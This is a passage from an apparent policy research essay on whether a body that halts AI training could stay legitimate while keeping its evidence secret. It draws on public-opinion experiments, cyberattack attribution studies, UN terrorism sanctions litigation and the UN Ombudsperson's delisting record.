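About 76 per cent would have kept the details secret in each of the foiled plots, but more than 80 per cent wanted the government to tell the truth about the crash. The survey also varied the chance that disclosure would do harm, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5. Support for disclosure was slightly higher at 1 in 100, but did not differ between 1 in 10 and 1 in 5. The kind of secret mattered far more than the stated risk of harm. Graduates favoured disclosure more than other people did, which may mean that AI engineers would too.

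The crash differed from the foiled plots in three ways. The government would have been lying as well as withholding information, the attack had killed people, and the purpose was to protect an industry instead of an investigation. Smith and colleagues cannot say which of these differences turned people against secrecy. Any of them would give a halting body reason to avoid a cover story, such as telling the public that a company had paused training for technical reasons. The foiled plots are more encouraging for a halting body, since withholding details to protect methods is close to withholding a report to protect an informant. But in those cases the agents had already caught everyone and needed nothing more from the public, whereas a halt would begin by demanding compliance.

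Germans also dislike secret negotiations. In July 2017, 2,575 members of a representative German panel read about an agreement between the European Union and Australia, either on trade or on the environment. Everyone read about the same likely benefits and drawbacks. One group also read that all proposals had gone online immediately, and another that the public had seen nothing until the talks were over. For both kinds of agreement, the share who rated it positively was about 20 percentage points lower in the second group. For the trade agreement, more than half of that gap arose because openness raised approval. Reading about secrecy lowered approval by only about 9 points compared with reading nothing about the process.

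In the German story, secrecy reduced support even though the public eventually saw the full agreement and could judge it. This suggests that if a halting body promised to publish its evidence once the danger had passed, it would still lose some support, even after keeping that promise.

### Accusations the public cannot check

The nearest equivalent to a trigger finding in this research is the attribution of a cyberattack, the official judgement of who carried it out. Agencies often base this judgement on classified sources, and ordinary people cannot check it. Their support for a response has to depend on who makes the accusation and how certain the accuser sounds.

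Kreps and Das (2017), in *Warring from the Virtual to the Real*, ran a survey experiment with 2,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Respondents read that CIA and FBI officials had blamed Russia for an attack that either emptied bank accounts or caused meltdowns at nuclear power stations. The officials said Russia was "probably" or "almost certainly" involved, and their assessment either had or lacked the support of both political parties.

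Backing from both parties raised public support for retaliatory sanctions, a similar cyberattack and airstrikes by about 6 percentage points each. Saying "almost certainly" instead of "probably" had no appreciable effect. American deaths had the largest effect on support for airstrikes, raising it by about 32 points. A body that halts AI training acts before anyone dies, so it could not draw on that kind of anger.

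Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, found that certainty does matter. They gave 2,025 Americans pairs of scenarios that stated, as a percentage, how certain it was who had carried out a cyberattack. For instance, intelligence sources might be 70 per cent certain that China was responsible in one scenario and 40 per cent certain that it was Britain in the other. Respondents chose whether to retaliate and against whom. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, and Georgia Tech's own account of the study, *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks*, puts the level needed for public support at about 60 per cent.

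That threshold depended on which country was suspected. At 50 per cent certainty, respondents were more inclined to retaliate against China than against Britain, and this preference for allies was stronger among Republicans. When the evidence was uncertain, people relied on their existing opinion of the country. Americans might therefore accept a finding against a Chinese developer on weak evidence but demand much stronger evidence against an American company. People in China might well demand stronger evidence against a Chinese developer than against an American one.

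Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, also found that certainty matters. They varied whether an attack was physical or digital, how much damage it did, how long it took to discover and how certain officials were about the culprit. Late discovery and uncertain attribution reduced support for retaliation, and together they mattered more than anything else in the scenario. Unlike Kreps and Das, they found no evidence that support depended on the scale of the attack.

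The disagreement about certainty may be due to wording. Kreps and Das suspect that their respondents could not tell "probably" from "almost certainly", whereas anyone can tell 40 per cent from 70. If so, a halting body should publish numbers wherever it safely can. For example, "Six in ten amateurs succeeded with the model and one in ten without it" (the figures are invented) would probably persuade more people than "the model gives decisive help".

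The 60 per cent threshold is a poor target for halts because it applies to punishing a country for something it may not have done. People may accept a precaution on less certain evidence than they would for a punishment. On the other hand, respondents took the stated percentage as given, whereas after a real finding, people who distrusted the halting body would distrust its percentage too.

Leal and Musgrave (2022), in *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, compared sources of support for an accusation. In one of their two experiments, Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly, and both responded much more favourably to assessments by independent experts than to those by intelligence agencies. This is probably the most useful result in this literature for a halting body, because it suggests that support from someone outside the agencies can make an accusation based on secret intelligence much more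 credible across party lines.

The comparison is limited by who controls the evidence. Private specialists can often study a cyberattack because the victims can give them access to the damaged computers. Outside experts could examine an unreleased AI model or the volunteers' conversations only if the developer or the halting body gave them access. A body that refused could expect little help from independent experts, and some might speak against it.

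Leal and Musgrave's other experiment separated belief in an accusation from support for acting on it. Endorsement by independent observers again had a similar effect on Democrats and Republicans. But when asked about retaliation, Democrats seemed to answer strategically, to avoid endorsing a proposal by then-President Donald Trump. Some people may likewise believe a trigger finding but oppose the halt because of who is calling for it, and more disclosure would not win them over.

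### Trust in intelligence agencies

Because a halting body would rely on national intelligence agencies, its credibility would depend partly on theirs. In the United States, those agencies have broad but uneven support. *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023-2024)* (Busby, Nguyen and Slick, 2026) reports that 62 per cent of Americans in 2024 thought the agencies vital to protecting the country, while 12 per cent saw them as a threat to civil liberties. Most thought them effective at preventing terrorist attacks (83 per cent) and discovering the plans of hostile governments (80 per cent), but only 48 per cent thought them effective at protecting privacy.

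These figures measure people's general views of the intelligence agencies, not whether they believe specific claims. A person can think the country needs the agencies and still doubt what they say about a particular AI model. Leal and Musgrave's respondents preferred independent experts even though most Americans value the agencies. The 80 per cent figure is the most relevant to a secret data centre, because finding one is the kind of task people think the agencies do well. The poll does not show that people also trust them to judge whether a model is dangerous.

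Opinion of the intelligence agencies varies by party. Support among Democrats rose after Joe Biden won the presidency in 2020 and stayed between 69 and 73 per cent from 2021 to 2024, while support among Republicans ranged from 51 to 67 per cent. More than seven in ten people who approved of Biden called the agencies vital, compared with about half of those who disapproved. Busby and colleagues consider the partisan divide more entrenched than in their earlier surveys. Their figures end before Trump returned to office in January 2025, which may have reversed some of this pattern.

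People's attitudes to secrecy also depend on who holds power. In *Partisan context and procedural values*, Berliner (2020) used a survey that asked the same Americans, before and after the 2016 presidential election, whether presidents should have more or less freedom to withhold documents. Berliner argues that people want fewer limits on a president they support and more on one they oppose. Some people who objected to the secrecy of a halt would therefore be objecting to the government that backed it, and an election could change their minds even if the evidence stayed secret.

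The halting body would not belong to any American party, but Americans would base their view of it partly on what party politicians said. The 6-point effect of bipartisan support that Kreps and Das found is therefore relevant, although the body cannot arrange such support by itself. The president's supporters would probably give more weight to the president's view than to anything in a statement of reasons.

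Mishandling secrets damages public trust more than keeping them does. *Documents and democracy* (Maxey and Butler, 2025) reports survey experiments that varied what kind of document the White House had classified and whether officials had handled top-secret documents properly. The public generally tolerated secrecy, but when officials had mishandled documents, respondents thought less of the president and had less confidence in democratic institutions as a whole. If a halting body leaked a dangerous protocol or classified an embarrassing mistake, it might similarly damage trust in international AI oversight as a whole and make its next order harder to defend. Unlike an established government, a new body would have few other sources of support after such a scandal.

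### Why the results seem to conflict

Myrick found that secrecy lowers approval, Travers and colleagues found that people think more highly of information when it is secret, and *Unnamed but Reassuring* reports that anonymous briefings increase support. These results can all be true because the researchers hid different things.

Myrick's respondents knew everything about the operation except why the government had concealed it. They had no secret information to impress them, so the secrecy could only count against the government. Participants in the experiments by Travers and colleagues judged information, or a decision by someone who had it, and the secrecy kept nothing from them that they were entitled to know. In the anonymous briefings, officials revealed a secret.

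A halt on undisclosed evidence would gain some acceptance because people assume that secret evidence is good, and lose some because they resent not seeing it. Travers and colleagues measured something like the gain, and Myrick something like the loss, but on different scales and with different people, so nobody can subtract the gain from the loss to find the net loss of legitimacy. I would guess that the loss is usually larger than the gain, since both Americans and Germans rated secret negotiations lower even though they might have assumed that the negotiators knew best.

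People's answers also depend on when they are asked. Before they know how a policy turned out, they rely more on procedure, as van den Bos and colleagues argued, so secrecy matters a lot to them. Once they know the result, it outweighs most other considerations, much as the outcome did in the Swedish experiments.

### How far the results apply to a halt

None of these experiments directly measured how much legitimacy a halt loses when the evidence for it is withheld. To do that, researchers would have to describe the same halt to two groups and show the evidence to only one. Myrick hid an operation, Travers and colleagues changed the label on documents that everyone could read, and the cyberattack researchers changed who endorsed an accusation or how certain it was. None of their scenarios involved AI training.

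Almost all the respondents were American, and most were judging their own government. Americans who accept secrecy from the White House are trusting officials they can vote out, at least indirectly. They could not vote out the officials of an international body, and a French or Indian citizen would have even less influence over one that the United States and China controlled. The German experiment suggests that Americans are not alone in disliking secrecy, but there too the negotiator was the respondents' own side, the European Union. Jardine and colleagues varied which country was accused, but the accusation always came from the respondents' own government, whereas in a halt it might come from abroad.

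The survey respondents also had nothing to lose by approving of a covert operation or recommending sanctions on Russia. Most people would be in a similar position at the start of a halt, since few work for an AI developer. That could change if the halt lasted long enough to affect their jobs or savings, or delayed a medical treatment they were hoping for. People who had accepted the order on trust might then start asking for the evidence.

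## Do states comply less when they cannot see the evidence?

Governments have more at stake than survey respondents do, and they have their own courts and intelligence services, so their past behavior is a better guide to how they would respond to a halt than opinion experiments are. The longest record comes from UN terrorism sanctions. After September 2001, the UN Security Council required every state to freeze the money of people it linked to al-Qaeda, often on intelligence that few governments had seen.

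### How a name got onto the list

The Council began these sanctions in October 1999 with Resolution 1267, which was meant to make the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden, and extended them to bin Laden and al-Qaeda in 2000. The 1267 Committee, made up of the Council's 15 members, kept the list of people and organisations under sanctions. A government proposed a name, usually from the files of its own security services. If no committee member objected, every state in the UN had to freeze their assets, stop them crossing its borders and keep weapons from them.

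In the months after the September 11 attacks, most names proposed for the UN sanctions list came from the United States. *Addressing Challenges to Targeted Sanctions* (Biersteker and Eckert 2009) reports that other Security Council members accepted these names with little or no questioning out of sympathy for the Americans, even when the United States did not share its intelligence. In a 2010 report by the Berlin legal group ECCHR, the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism considered it obvious that the council's 15 members would not show each other their intelligence. One government's assertion that it had evidence could be enough to add a name to the list.

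The al-Qaeda part of the list grew by 123 names in 2001 (Cortright 2009, *Patterns of Implementation*). US officials have since conceded that the evidence for these early listings was weak. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge whom the UN later appointed to review listings, recalled that the people listed got no notice, no reasons and no means of appeal (talk summarised in O'Reilly 2013, *UN Sanctions, Human Rights and the Ombudsperson*).

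Secrecy therefore had almost no effect on states' acceptance of the Council's decisions at first, but a body that halts AI training before any disaster has happened could not expect the same deference. The Council also approved weak cases because it deferred to Washington, and names it added in 2001 and 2002 led to the best-known lawsuits.

### Courts and parliaments object

The UN Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its sanctions list in October 2001, and an EU regulation froze his assets across Europe. He asked the EU's courts to annul the regulation. A lower court refused in 2005, holding that obligations under the UN Charter come first. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice, the EU's top court, overturned that ruling. It held that the EU had to respect fundamental rights when carrying out the Council's decision, though it left the decision itself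 in place. The EU therefore had to tell Kadi why he was listed and let an independent body hear his answer. The court gave it three months to comply.

The 1267 Committee then supplied a summary of its reasons, as Security Council Report's *May 2009 Monthly Forecast* (2009) records. The EU passed the summary to Kadi, considered his reply and listed him again in November 2008. He sued again and won in the lower court in 2010. The Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2013 because it required evidence for at least one of the stated reasons and nobody had produced any. Governments could keep sensitive material from Kadi, but if they also kept it from the judges, the judges would decide without it.

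On the ladder of disclosure, the EU had moved from giving only its conclusion to giving a statement of reasons, and its judges also wanted someone independent to see the evidence. American judges were more easily satisfied, and in March 2012 a US court upheld the United States' separate listing of Kadi.

Britain's Supreme Court dealt with the same problem in its first case, *HM Treasury v Ahmed*. The Treasury had frozen the assets of five men under orders that ministers had made without a vote in Parliament. It suspected some of the men itself, and others were on the UN list. In January 2010 the court held that the general power ministers relied on, in a 1946 act, did not allow them to override basic rights such as access to a court. One of the men, an Egyptian living in London, was still on the UN list, and Britain had kept his assets frozen even after asking the committee to remove him.

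In Switzerland, parliament objected. Youssef Nada, an elderly banker, lived in a tiny Italian enclave in Switzerland, and the travel ban confined him there for years, even after Swiss prosecutors had investigated him and dropped the case for lack of evidence. In 2009 the upper house voted unanimously to stop applying the sanctions to people in his position. Biersteker and Eckert report that the motion covered anyone who had been listed for more than three years without coming before a court, had no independent body to appeal to, had not been indicted and faced no new evidence. The lower house backed the motion in 2010.

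Other governments kept applying the sanctions while campaigning for better procedures, as the Group of Like-Minded States on Targeted Sanctions has done since 2005. *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) lists 13 members, including Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Costa Rica and Chile. Sweden had a particular reason to care because the early lists had included Swedish citizens of Somali origin. None of the 13 is a permanent member of the Council, so they had to persuade the states that controlled the list.

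### What the Council lost

Very little of this became open refusal. Kadi won in 2008 and again in 2010, yet his European assets stayed frozen until the committee delisted him in October 2012. Two weeks after the *Ahmed* ruling, Parliament passed an emergency law restoring the freezes that Britain had imposed based on its own suspicions. The EU regulation still covered the men on the UN list. Biersteker and van den Herik write that the real fear in those years was that the EU's top court might order European states to stop carrying out binding Council decisions, and that the rest of the world might then treat such decisions as optional.

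Governments may also have proposed fewer names for listing, though this is harder to measure. In May 2009 a group of governments pressing for reform warned that states were withholding names because they feared lawsuits at home and listings they could never reverse. Cortright's figures are consistent with this. The committee added 77 al-Qaeda names in 2003, 24 in 2006 and 7 in 2009, although it added 32 in 2008. But additions may instead have fallen because the committee had already listed the most important people, or because al-Qaeda was losing support by 2009.

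Enforcement was poor from the start. In the first two years of the travel ban, states reported no stops of listed people at their borders, and by 2009 the few stops they had reported were all cases of mistaken identity. One Swedish citizen travelled freely around Europe while on the list. The frozen assets that UN monitors could count fell from $93.4 million in January 2006 to $85 million in November 2007. That drop is weak evidence of resistance, because it included a correction by one state and Taliban money released to the Afghan government, and many states thought they had no duty to report.

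Secrecy was probably not the main cause of this problem. In November 2009, Cortright, Lopez and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Human Rights and Targeted Sanctions* that the controversy over fairness had made it harder for some states to comply. A month later, after looking at the numbers, Cortright concluded that doubts about fairness might reinforce the problem but were not its main cause. Many states lacked the laws to freeze money or the means to check passports, and a study of 18 countries by the IMF and the World Bank found weaknesses in all of them. Cortright's conclusion is more credible because the Swedish, Finnish and Belgian governments, which wanted fairer procedures, helped pay for his research and would presumably have preferred to hear that unfairness was undermining the sanctions.

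The UN's own monitors agreed, writing in the UN Security Council's *Thirteenth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Implementation Monitoring Team* (2012) that they had struggled to find examples of non-compliance and that states rarely made a political decision to disobey. They did describe "half-hearted compliance" by states that held a listed person's assets but did not think the person dangerous. This is probably the best direct evidence in the record that secrecy weakens compliance, because those governments trusted their own assessment over the committee's. The monitors had to work with these governments, however, so they may have been slow to accuse them of bad faith.

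They also reported that the same few countries were still proposing nearly all the names in 2012, even though the Council had by then introduced published reasons, regular reviews and an independent Ombudsperson. If secrecy and unfairness had been the main deterrent, more governments should have proposed names. Wachtel, in *Assessing the Utility of the UN's Terrorism Sanctions Regime*, found the same pattern a decade later. Most proposals came from the United States, Britain and Russia, while countries that suffered many attacks, such as Iraq and Indonesia, held back. Wachtel thinks their officials either feared becoming targets or saw the sanctions as a Western project.

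Other UN lists also suggest that good evidence did not produce action where governments had little interest in acting. The committee for Sudan had listed only four people by late 2009, even though it had expert panels reporting detailed evidence about particular people. The committee for Côte d'Ivoire had listed three. The Iran list, which had no such panel until 2010, grew to 75 names in three years because powerful states wanted to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

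Some of the harm does not show up in compliance figures. Cortright notes that officials spent so long protecting listings from lawsuits that procedure sometimes got more attention than enforcement. The committee reviewed all 488 names on its list between 2008 and 2010. *Due Process and Targeted Sanctions* (Eckert and Biersteker, 2012) reports complaints from national officials that this work distracted the committee from enforcement and from the changing threat. A halting body that was careless with its first findings could likewise spend years defending them.

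Wachtel notes that states also found the sanctions easier to apply once the Council demanded fuller identification and a summary of reasons, and that listed people learned more about the accusations. Early entries had often lacked birth dates or passport numbers, so banks could not tell a suspect from a stranger with the same name. Customs officers looking for smuggled chips during a halt would also need to know what to look for, even if they trusted the halting body.

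### Lockerbie and the African states

The clearest open refusal concerned an older set of sanctions. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. Britain and the United States charged two Libyan intelligence agents in 1991 and demanded that Libya hand them over. When Libya did not, the Security Council banned arms sales to the country and flights to and from it, and later added financial sanctions. The charges were public, but the two governments planned to present their evidence only at a trial in one of their own courts. Libya offered a trial in a neutral country.

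In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity, which included almost every African state, resolved that its members would stop observing the sanctions in September unless Britain and the United States accepted a neutral trial. Flights for religious, humanitarian or OAU business would resume at once, and several African presidents soon flew to Libya. In August Britain and the United States agreed to a trial before Scottish judges in the Netherlands. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999, and the Security Council suspended the sanctions.

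The African governments had demanded an impartial place to test the evidence, but did not insist on seeing it themselves. At the trial, the defence fought for fuller versions of CIA cables about the prosecution's main Libyan informant, which it had first received with large parts blacked out. The fuller versions helped convince the judges that he was mostly unreliable. The neutral court tested a secret source in this way and still convicted one defendant, while acquitting the other, in January 2001.

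But fairness alone probably did not move the African states. Libya had spent heavily on friends in Africa and had supported liberation movements there, and its neighbours risked little by ignoring a flight ban. In *The Strategic Use of Liberalism* (2005), Hurd argues that Libya won support by using the Council's own principles, such as the right to an impartial trial, to argue against the sanctions. A government's complaint about procedure can be self-serving and still persuade others because it is fair. It is also unclear from this case whether the neutral trial would have restored compliance, since the sanctions ended once Libya handed over the suspects.

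A developer's home government could make a similar demand during a halt, such as having scientists from uninvolved countries examine the test results. The accusers in the Lockerbie case took seven years to concede a neutral trial, and a halt could not wait that long. The halting body would have to agree on neutral examiners before any evidence emerged.

### Iraq and the warnings about Ukraine

States may also disbelieve secret evidence because an earlier claim proved false. On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and described mobile laboratories reported by an informant whom American officials had never properly questioned. The informant had made the laboratories up. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles.

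Powell had disclosed far more than the 1267 Committee usually saw, but he still failed to win over the Council. Undecided members such as Mexico and Chile would not support a resolution authorising war despite heavy pressure, and the United States and Britain dropped it because they lacked the votes. Several governments that opposed the war suspected Iraq of keeping some weapons, but they thought war was the wrong response or wanted to give the UN's inspectors more time. A government could also accept a trigger finding and still think a worldwide halt was the wrong response.

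The false claim made later ones harder to believe. In August 2013 the British government published a summary of its intelligence that Syria's government had used chemical weapons, and asked Parliament to support military action. The House of Commons refused by 285 votes to 272. The prime minister, David Cameron, told the House that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. MPs also feared another long war, so disbelief was not the only reason for the result.

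The warnings about Ukraine are a better test, because American and British officials were asking others to believe a prediction and had ruled out sending troops to fight. From late 2021 they shared intelligence with allies and released some of it to the public, including a claim that Russia planned to film a fake attack as a pretext for invading. When a State Department spokesman gave no proof of that claim, the Associated Press reporter Matt Lee brought up the weapons of mass destruction that were never found in Iraq. Before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, French and German officials doubted that it would attempt a full invasion, and Ukraine's president played down the danger.

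Iraq only partly explains these doubts. France's military chief, Thierry Burkhard, later said French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to take too heavy a toll on Russia. The French had seen much of the same evidence but drew a different conclusion. Belief also mattered less than one might expect, since European governments helped prepare sanctions while still doubting they would need them.

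The Americans recovered some credibility within weeks, when the invasion proved them right. A successful halt would not prove the body right in this way, but a false alarm might be exposed, for example if a state secretly resumed training and nothing happened. A mistaken first finding could therefore damage the body's credibility for much longer than a correct one would help it.

### Fair procedure between governments

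Experiments on procedural justice deal with individuals, but Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman have studied whether it matters between states. In two works from 2014, *Procedures Matter* on trade and *Bargaining over Weapons* on arms control, they rated how well past negotiations had respected four principles of fair procedure: transparency, fair representation of the parties, fair treatment of them, and their freedom to accept or reject the result. Agreements tended to be more effective when the negotiations had been fairer. In trade, this seems to be partly because governments that felt fairly treated did more joint problem-solving and less hard bargaining.

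This is some evidence that governments respond to procedure as well as to what they get, but it does not separate cause from effect very well, because states that already trust each other find it easier both to negotiate openly and to reach a good agreement. Albin and Druckman studied how governments make agreements, whereas a trigger finding would come later, when a government that had signed a treaty voluntarily received a binding order. Their results therefore apply best to the drafting of the treaty. A state that helped decide who may see hazardous evidence would have less reason to feel cheated when the halting body withheld it.

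### Secrecy, courts or interest?

Two schools disagree about why states comply with international agreements. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally intend to keep their agreements. When states fail, it is usually because the rules are unclear, they lack money or skill, or the necessary changes take time. Chayes and Chayes therefore favored clarifying the rules, settling disputes and helping struggling states, and they thought punishment was rarely much use.

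George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. They called an agreement deep if it requires states to depart far from what they would do without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state gains by cheating while the others comply, and the heavier the punishment needed to prevent cheating.

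Much of the record on terrorism sanctions fits Chayes and Chayes's account. Most failures came from weak laws, unguarded borders and bad data, and better entries on the list helped. But the sanctions were also shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. Most states had no listed person's money to freeze, so obeying required almost nothing of them. In the terms used earlier for a developer's decision, *B* (the gain from defying the order) was close to zero, so even a government that thought the list illegitimate had little reason to defy it.

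The most effective pressure on reluctant states came from outside the UN. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, keeps a "grey list" of countries with weak financial controls, and banks often avoid those countries. Wachtel judges the threat of grey-listing more effective than any duty under the UN's counterterrorism resolutions. That supports Downs and colleagues, though the task force also publishes its standards and its assessments of each country, so a government can see what it has done wrong.

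Most of the states that objected to the secrecy had strong courts, or a parliament that took up a constituent's case. Neither material interest nor secrecy alone explains who objected. Sweden and Switzerland objected even though they had little to gain from helping suspected financiers of terrorism. Russia and China had not seen the American intelligence either, yet they resisted reforms that would have let an outsider second-guess the Council. France and Britain, which had seats on the Council and proposed names themselves, led the push there for fairer procedures once they feared, as Wachtel describes, that a European ruling might stop them from applying the sanctions. The judges objected to the secrecy, while their governments wanted to avoid having to disobey either the judges or the UN.

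Governments can also use secret listings as an excuse when it suits them. Canada refused a passport to Abousfian Abdelrazik, a citizen stranded in Sudan, saying the UN list required it. In June 2009 a Canadian court ordered the government to let him come home, and found that Canada's intelligence service had asked for his arrest in Sudan. The case supports Hurd's warning that a state's motive cannot be inferred from its compliance.

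A halt would be among the deepest agreements states have ever made. For the few countries with leading AI companies, *B* would be enormous, and doubts about a danger they had seen no evidence of could be enough to make them defy the halt. In countries with independent courts, a company could also challenge the national law that carried out the halt, as Kadi challenged the EU regulation, and judges might grant the company an exemption that the government had never asked for.

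A halt would require as little change from most other countries as the terrorism sanctions did, and few would refuse it openly. But the halting body would need their active help, such as reporting suspicious data centres, tracing chips and refusing to host training that had moved abroad. Governments held back from such work under the terrorism sanctions even after the procedures had improved, so showing them more of the evidence would probably not be enough to get them to help.

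## Did the UN Ombudsperson repair the legitimacy of secret-evidence sanctions?

The Security Council made its most ambitious response to its critics in December 2009, when it created the Office of the Ombudsperson for the al-Qaeda sanctions list (which now also covers Islamic State). The Ombudsperson is an independent reviewer who can read evidence that listed people may not see and recommends whether they should stay on the list. This is the step on the ladder of disclosure at which a vetted outsider sees the evidence, and a body that orders AI training halts would probably be tempted to copy it.

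Earlier remedies did not let anyone outside the committee see the evidence. From 2002 a listed person could ask their own government to take up the case with the government that had proposed the listing, but their own government could refuse. From 2006 they could write to the Focal Point, an official in the UN Secretariat who forwarded requests to the committee without judging them.

### One request from start to finish

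The UN keeps petitioners' names secret unless it delists them, as it did Yassine Chekkouri in 2024. The *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) lists the dates of his case.

The office sent Chekkouri's request to the committee on 23 June 2023 and began gathering information. At this stage the Ombudsperson searches public sources and requests facts and documents from the committee's members, the state that proposed the listing and the petitioner's home state. This stage normally takes four months but took six in Chekkouri's case.

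A dialogue with the petitioner follows. It normally lasts two months, but here it lasted four. The Ombudsperson usually travels to interview the petitioner in person, partly to judge whether the petitioner is credible and has really broken with the group. Petitioners may bring a lawyer, and more than half have.

The Ombudsperson then writes a comprehensive report, which analyses the information and recommends a decision. The committee received the report on Chekkouri on 23 April 2024, heard the Ombudsperson present it on 21 June and delisted Chekkouri on 23 August. Two weeks later Chekkouri received a copy with the sensitive parts blacked out.

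### What happens when the committee disagrees

At first the committee could delist someone only by consensus, so any of its 15 members could keep a name on the list whatever the Ombudsperson recommended. In 2011 Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, proposed changes that led the Security Council to reverse this rule. Under the "reverse consensus" of Resolution 1989, a recommendation to keep someone on the list stands, while a recommendation to delist takes effect after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to reject it. If they disagree, a member can have the question sent to the Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

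Biersteker and van den Herik report that the Council has never overturned a recommendation. The rule makes recommendations easy to accept, because a government that dislikes a delisting can let the 60 days run out instead of voting for it. Recent decision dates fit this explanation. The committee decided three refusals on the day it heard the report, while two delistings came 60 and 63 days after the report was heard.

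### The standard of proof and the secret files

The Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough information to provide a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing, a much lower standard than a criminal court's. Prost chose it because the sanctions are meant to prevent attacks, not to punish, and because much of the material is intelligence that a criminal court might never admit.

The UN Office of the Ombudsperson considers whether a person should be on the sanctions list now. In its September 2024 report, the Office explained that it does not review the original decision or make assumptions about what the committee knew at the time. Someone who has left al-Qaeda can therefore come off the list even if the listing was once justified. This spares the committee from admitting a mistake, but a person who was innocent all along gets no ruling that the committee was wrong.

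The Ombudsperson cannot force any state to hand over evidence. The office relies on agreements in which a state sets out in advance how it will share classified material and how much of it the comprehensive report may reveal. By March 2025 the office had 22 such agreements or arrangements, covering roughly one UN member in nine, and one more for a single occasion. The number had not changed in a year. Even under an agreement, the state decides what to share, and the Ombudsperson must respect its restrictions.

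The office has one way to put pressure on states that withhold information. In the *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (March 2024), then-Ombudsperson Richard Malanjum, a Malaysian judge, wrote that missing information cannot automatically count against the petitioner and may suggest that nothing exists to justify the listing. A state that wants to keep a name on the list therefore has a reason to show the Ombudsperson material that it would never publish.

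Many states still make little effort to support the listings they proposed. In the half-year that the March report covers, Malanjum asked seven states for such support. Five replied, and at least one of them gave only its position on the request. Malanjum complained that such states often took a "hands-off" approach. Other governments have obstructed the Ombudsperson's work. In 2021, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2021), a petitioner's home state warned that it would stop the then Ombudsperson from meeting the petitioner, and the interview took place by video instead.

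### Results so far

The UN Office of the Ombudsperson had accepted 112 delisting requests by 28 March 2025, according to its *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The sanctions committee had decided 105 of them after a full review, granting 72 (69 per cent) and refusing 33. As a result, 67 people and 28 organisations came off the list. The committee removed another name through the office on 9 June 2025, according to a UN notice reposted by Bahamas Customs. The five cases it decided between July 2024 and March 2025 each took between twelve and a half and fourteen months.

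By February 2018 the committee had granted 57 of 74 requests (77 per cent), according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson. Since then it has granted 15 of 31 (48 per cent). The most likely reason for the drop is that people with weak or outdated listings applied first. Later listings may also have had better evidence, because the Council had tightened its rules by then.

A reviewer who recommends removal in most cases is clearly not just approving existing listings. But the high success rate is also evidence that many listings were poor or out of date. Because the Ombudsperson considers only whether a listing is justified now, we cannot tell from the totals how many people should never have been listed.

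Requests have also become rarer. The office had accepted 79 by August 2017 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2017) but only 33 more in the next seven and a half years, although more than 300 names remained on the list in 2025. Malanjum thought many listed people, especially in South-East Asia, had never heard of the office, and in March 2024 proposed that every new listing go to the Ombudsperson automatically.

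### The critics

In September 2012 Ben Emmerson, then the UN Special Rapporteur on counterterrorism and human rights, reported on the Ombudsperson's office. According to the Charity & Security Network's summary, he concluded that it did not meet human rights standards because the Ombudsperson could neither decide cases nor make states provide information. He wanted the Security Council to turn the office into an "Independent Designations Adjudicator" whose decisions would be final.

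The Council's record since then has weakened the first objection. If the committee follows every recommendation, the Ombudsperson in effect makes the decision. Biersteker and van den Herik accept that this is an effective remedy in practice, though not in law. The second objection is as strong as before, because a reviewer can test only the evidence that states choose to show.

Listed people still cannot see much of that evidence. In 2021 the Council began giving them an edited copy of the comprehensive report instead of only a summary, and it wrote the practice into its rules in June 2024. Malanjum thought the copy gave them a nearly complete picture, but they receive it after the decision, too late to respond to the evidence. During the interview, the Ombudsperson can tell a petitioner only what the states that supplied the evidence allow.

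The public sees less still, because the comprehensive reports are all confidential. Outsiders can count the delistings but cannot check whether the reasoning is sound or whether similar cases get similar treatment. In 2024 Malanjum suggested publishing edited reports on people who had come off the list, but worried that states would then share less in future cases. A reviewer of AI training halts would face the same choice, since intelligence agencies may share less if the reviewer publishes more.

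The office's independence is also fragile. The UN hires the Ombudsperson as a consultant, so Malanjum was not entitled to a UN travel document, and officials in several countries did not recognise the certificate it issued instead. The department that runs the office also serves the committee whose decisions the Ombudsperson reviews. In late 2024 and early 2025, a UN cash shortage delayed translations and forced Malanjum to postpone an interview.

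The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2023) warned the committee that these arrangements made the office look less independent than it was. Malanjum added that no party had ever approached the Ombudsperson, directly or indirectly. Ten months later, the September 2024 report reminded states not to "influence or coax" the Ombudsperson towards an outcome, but it did not say that any state had tried.

Malanjum announced in March 2025 that he would leave that October, although the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024) had extended his appointment to February 2027. The committee had no chair in February 2026, as the cover letter to the UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) shows. Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) reported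 that in August the Council still had not agreed who would lead its committees that year.

*Disobeying the Security Council* (2011), by the international lawyer Antonios Tzanakopoulos, argues that states may lawfully refuse to apply sanctions that break the Council's own legal obligations, as a way of pressing it to obey the law. If that is right, the Council may have created the Ombudsperson's office less out of a sense of fairness than because of the threat of disobedience. The timing supports this, since the Council created both the Focal Point and the Ombudsperson while Kadi's lawsuits were going through the EU's courts.

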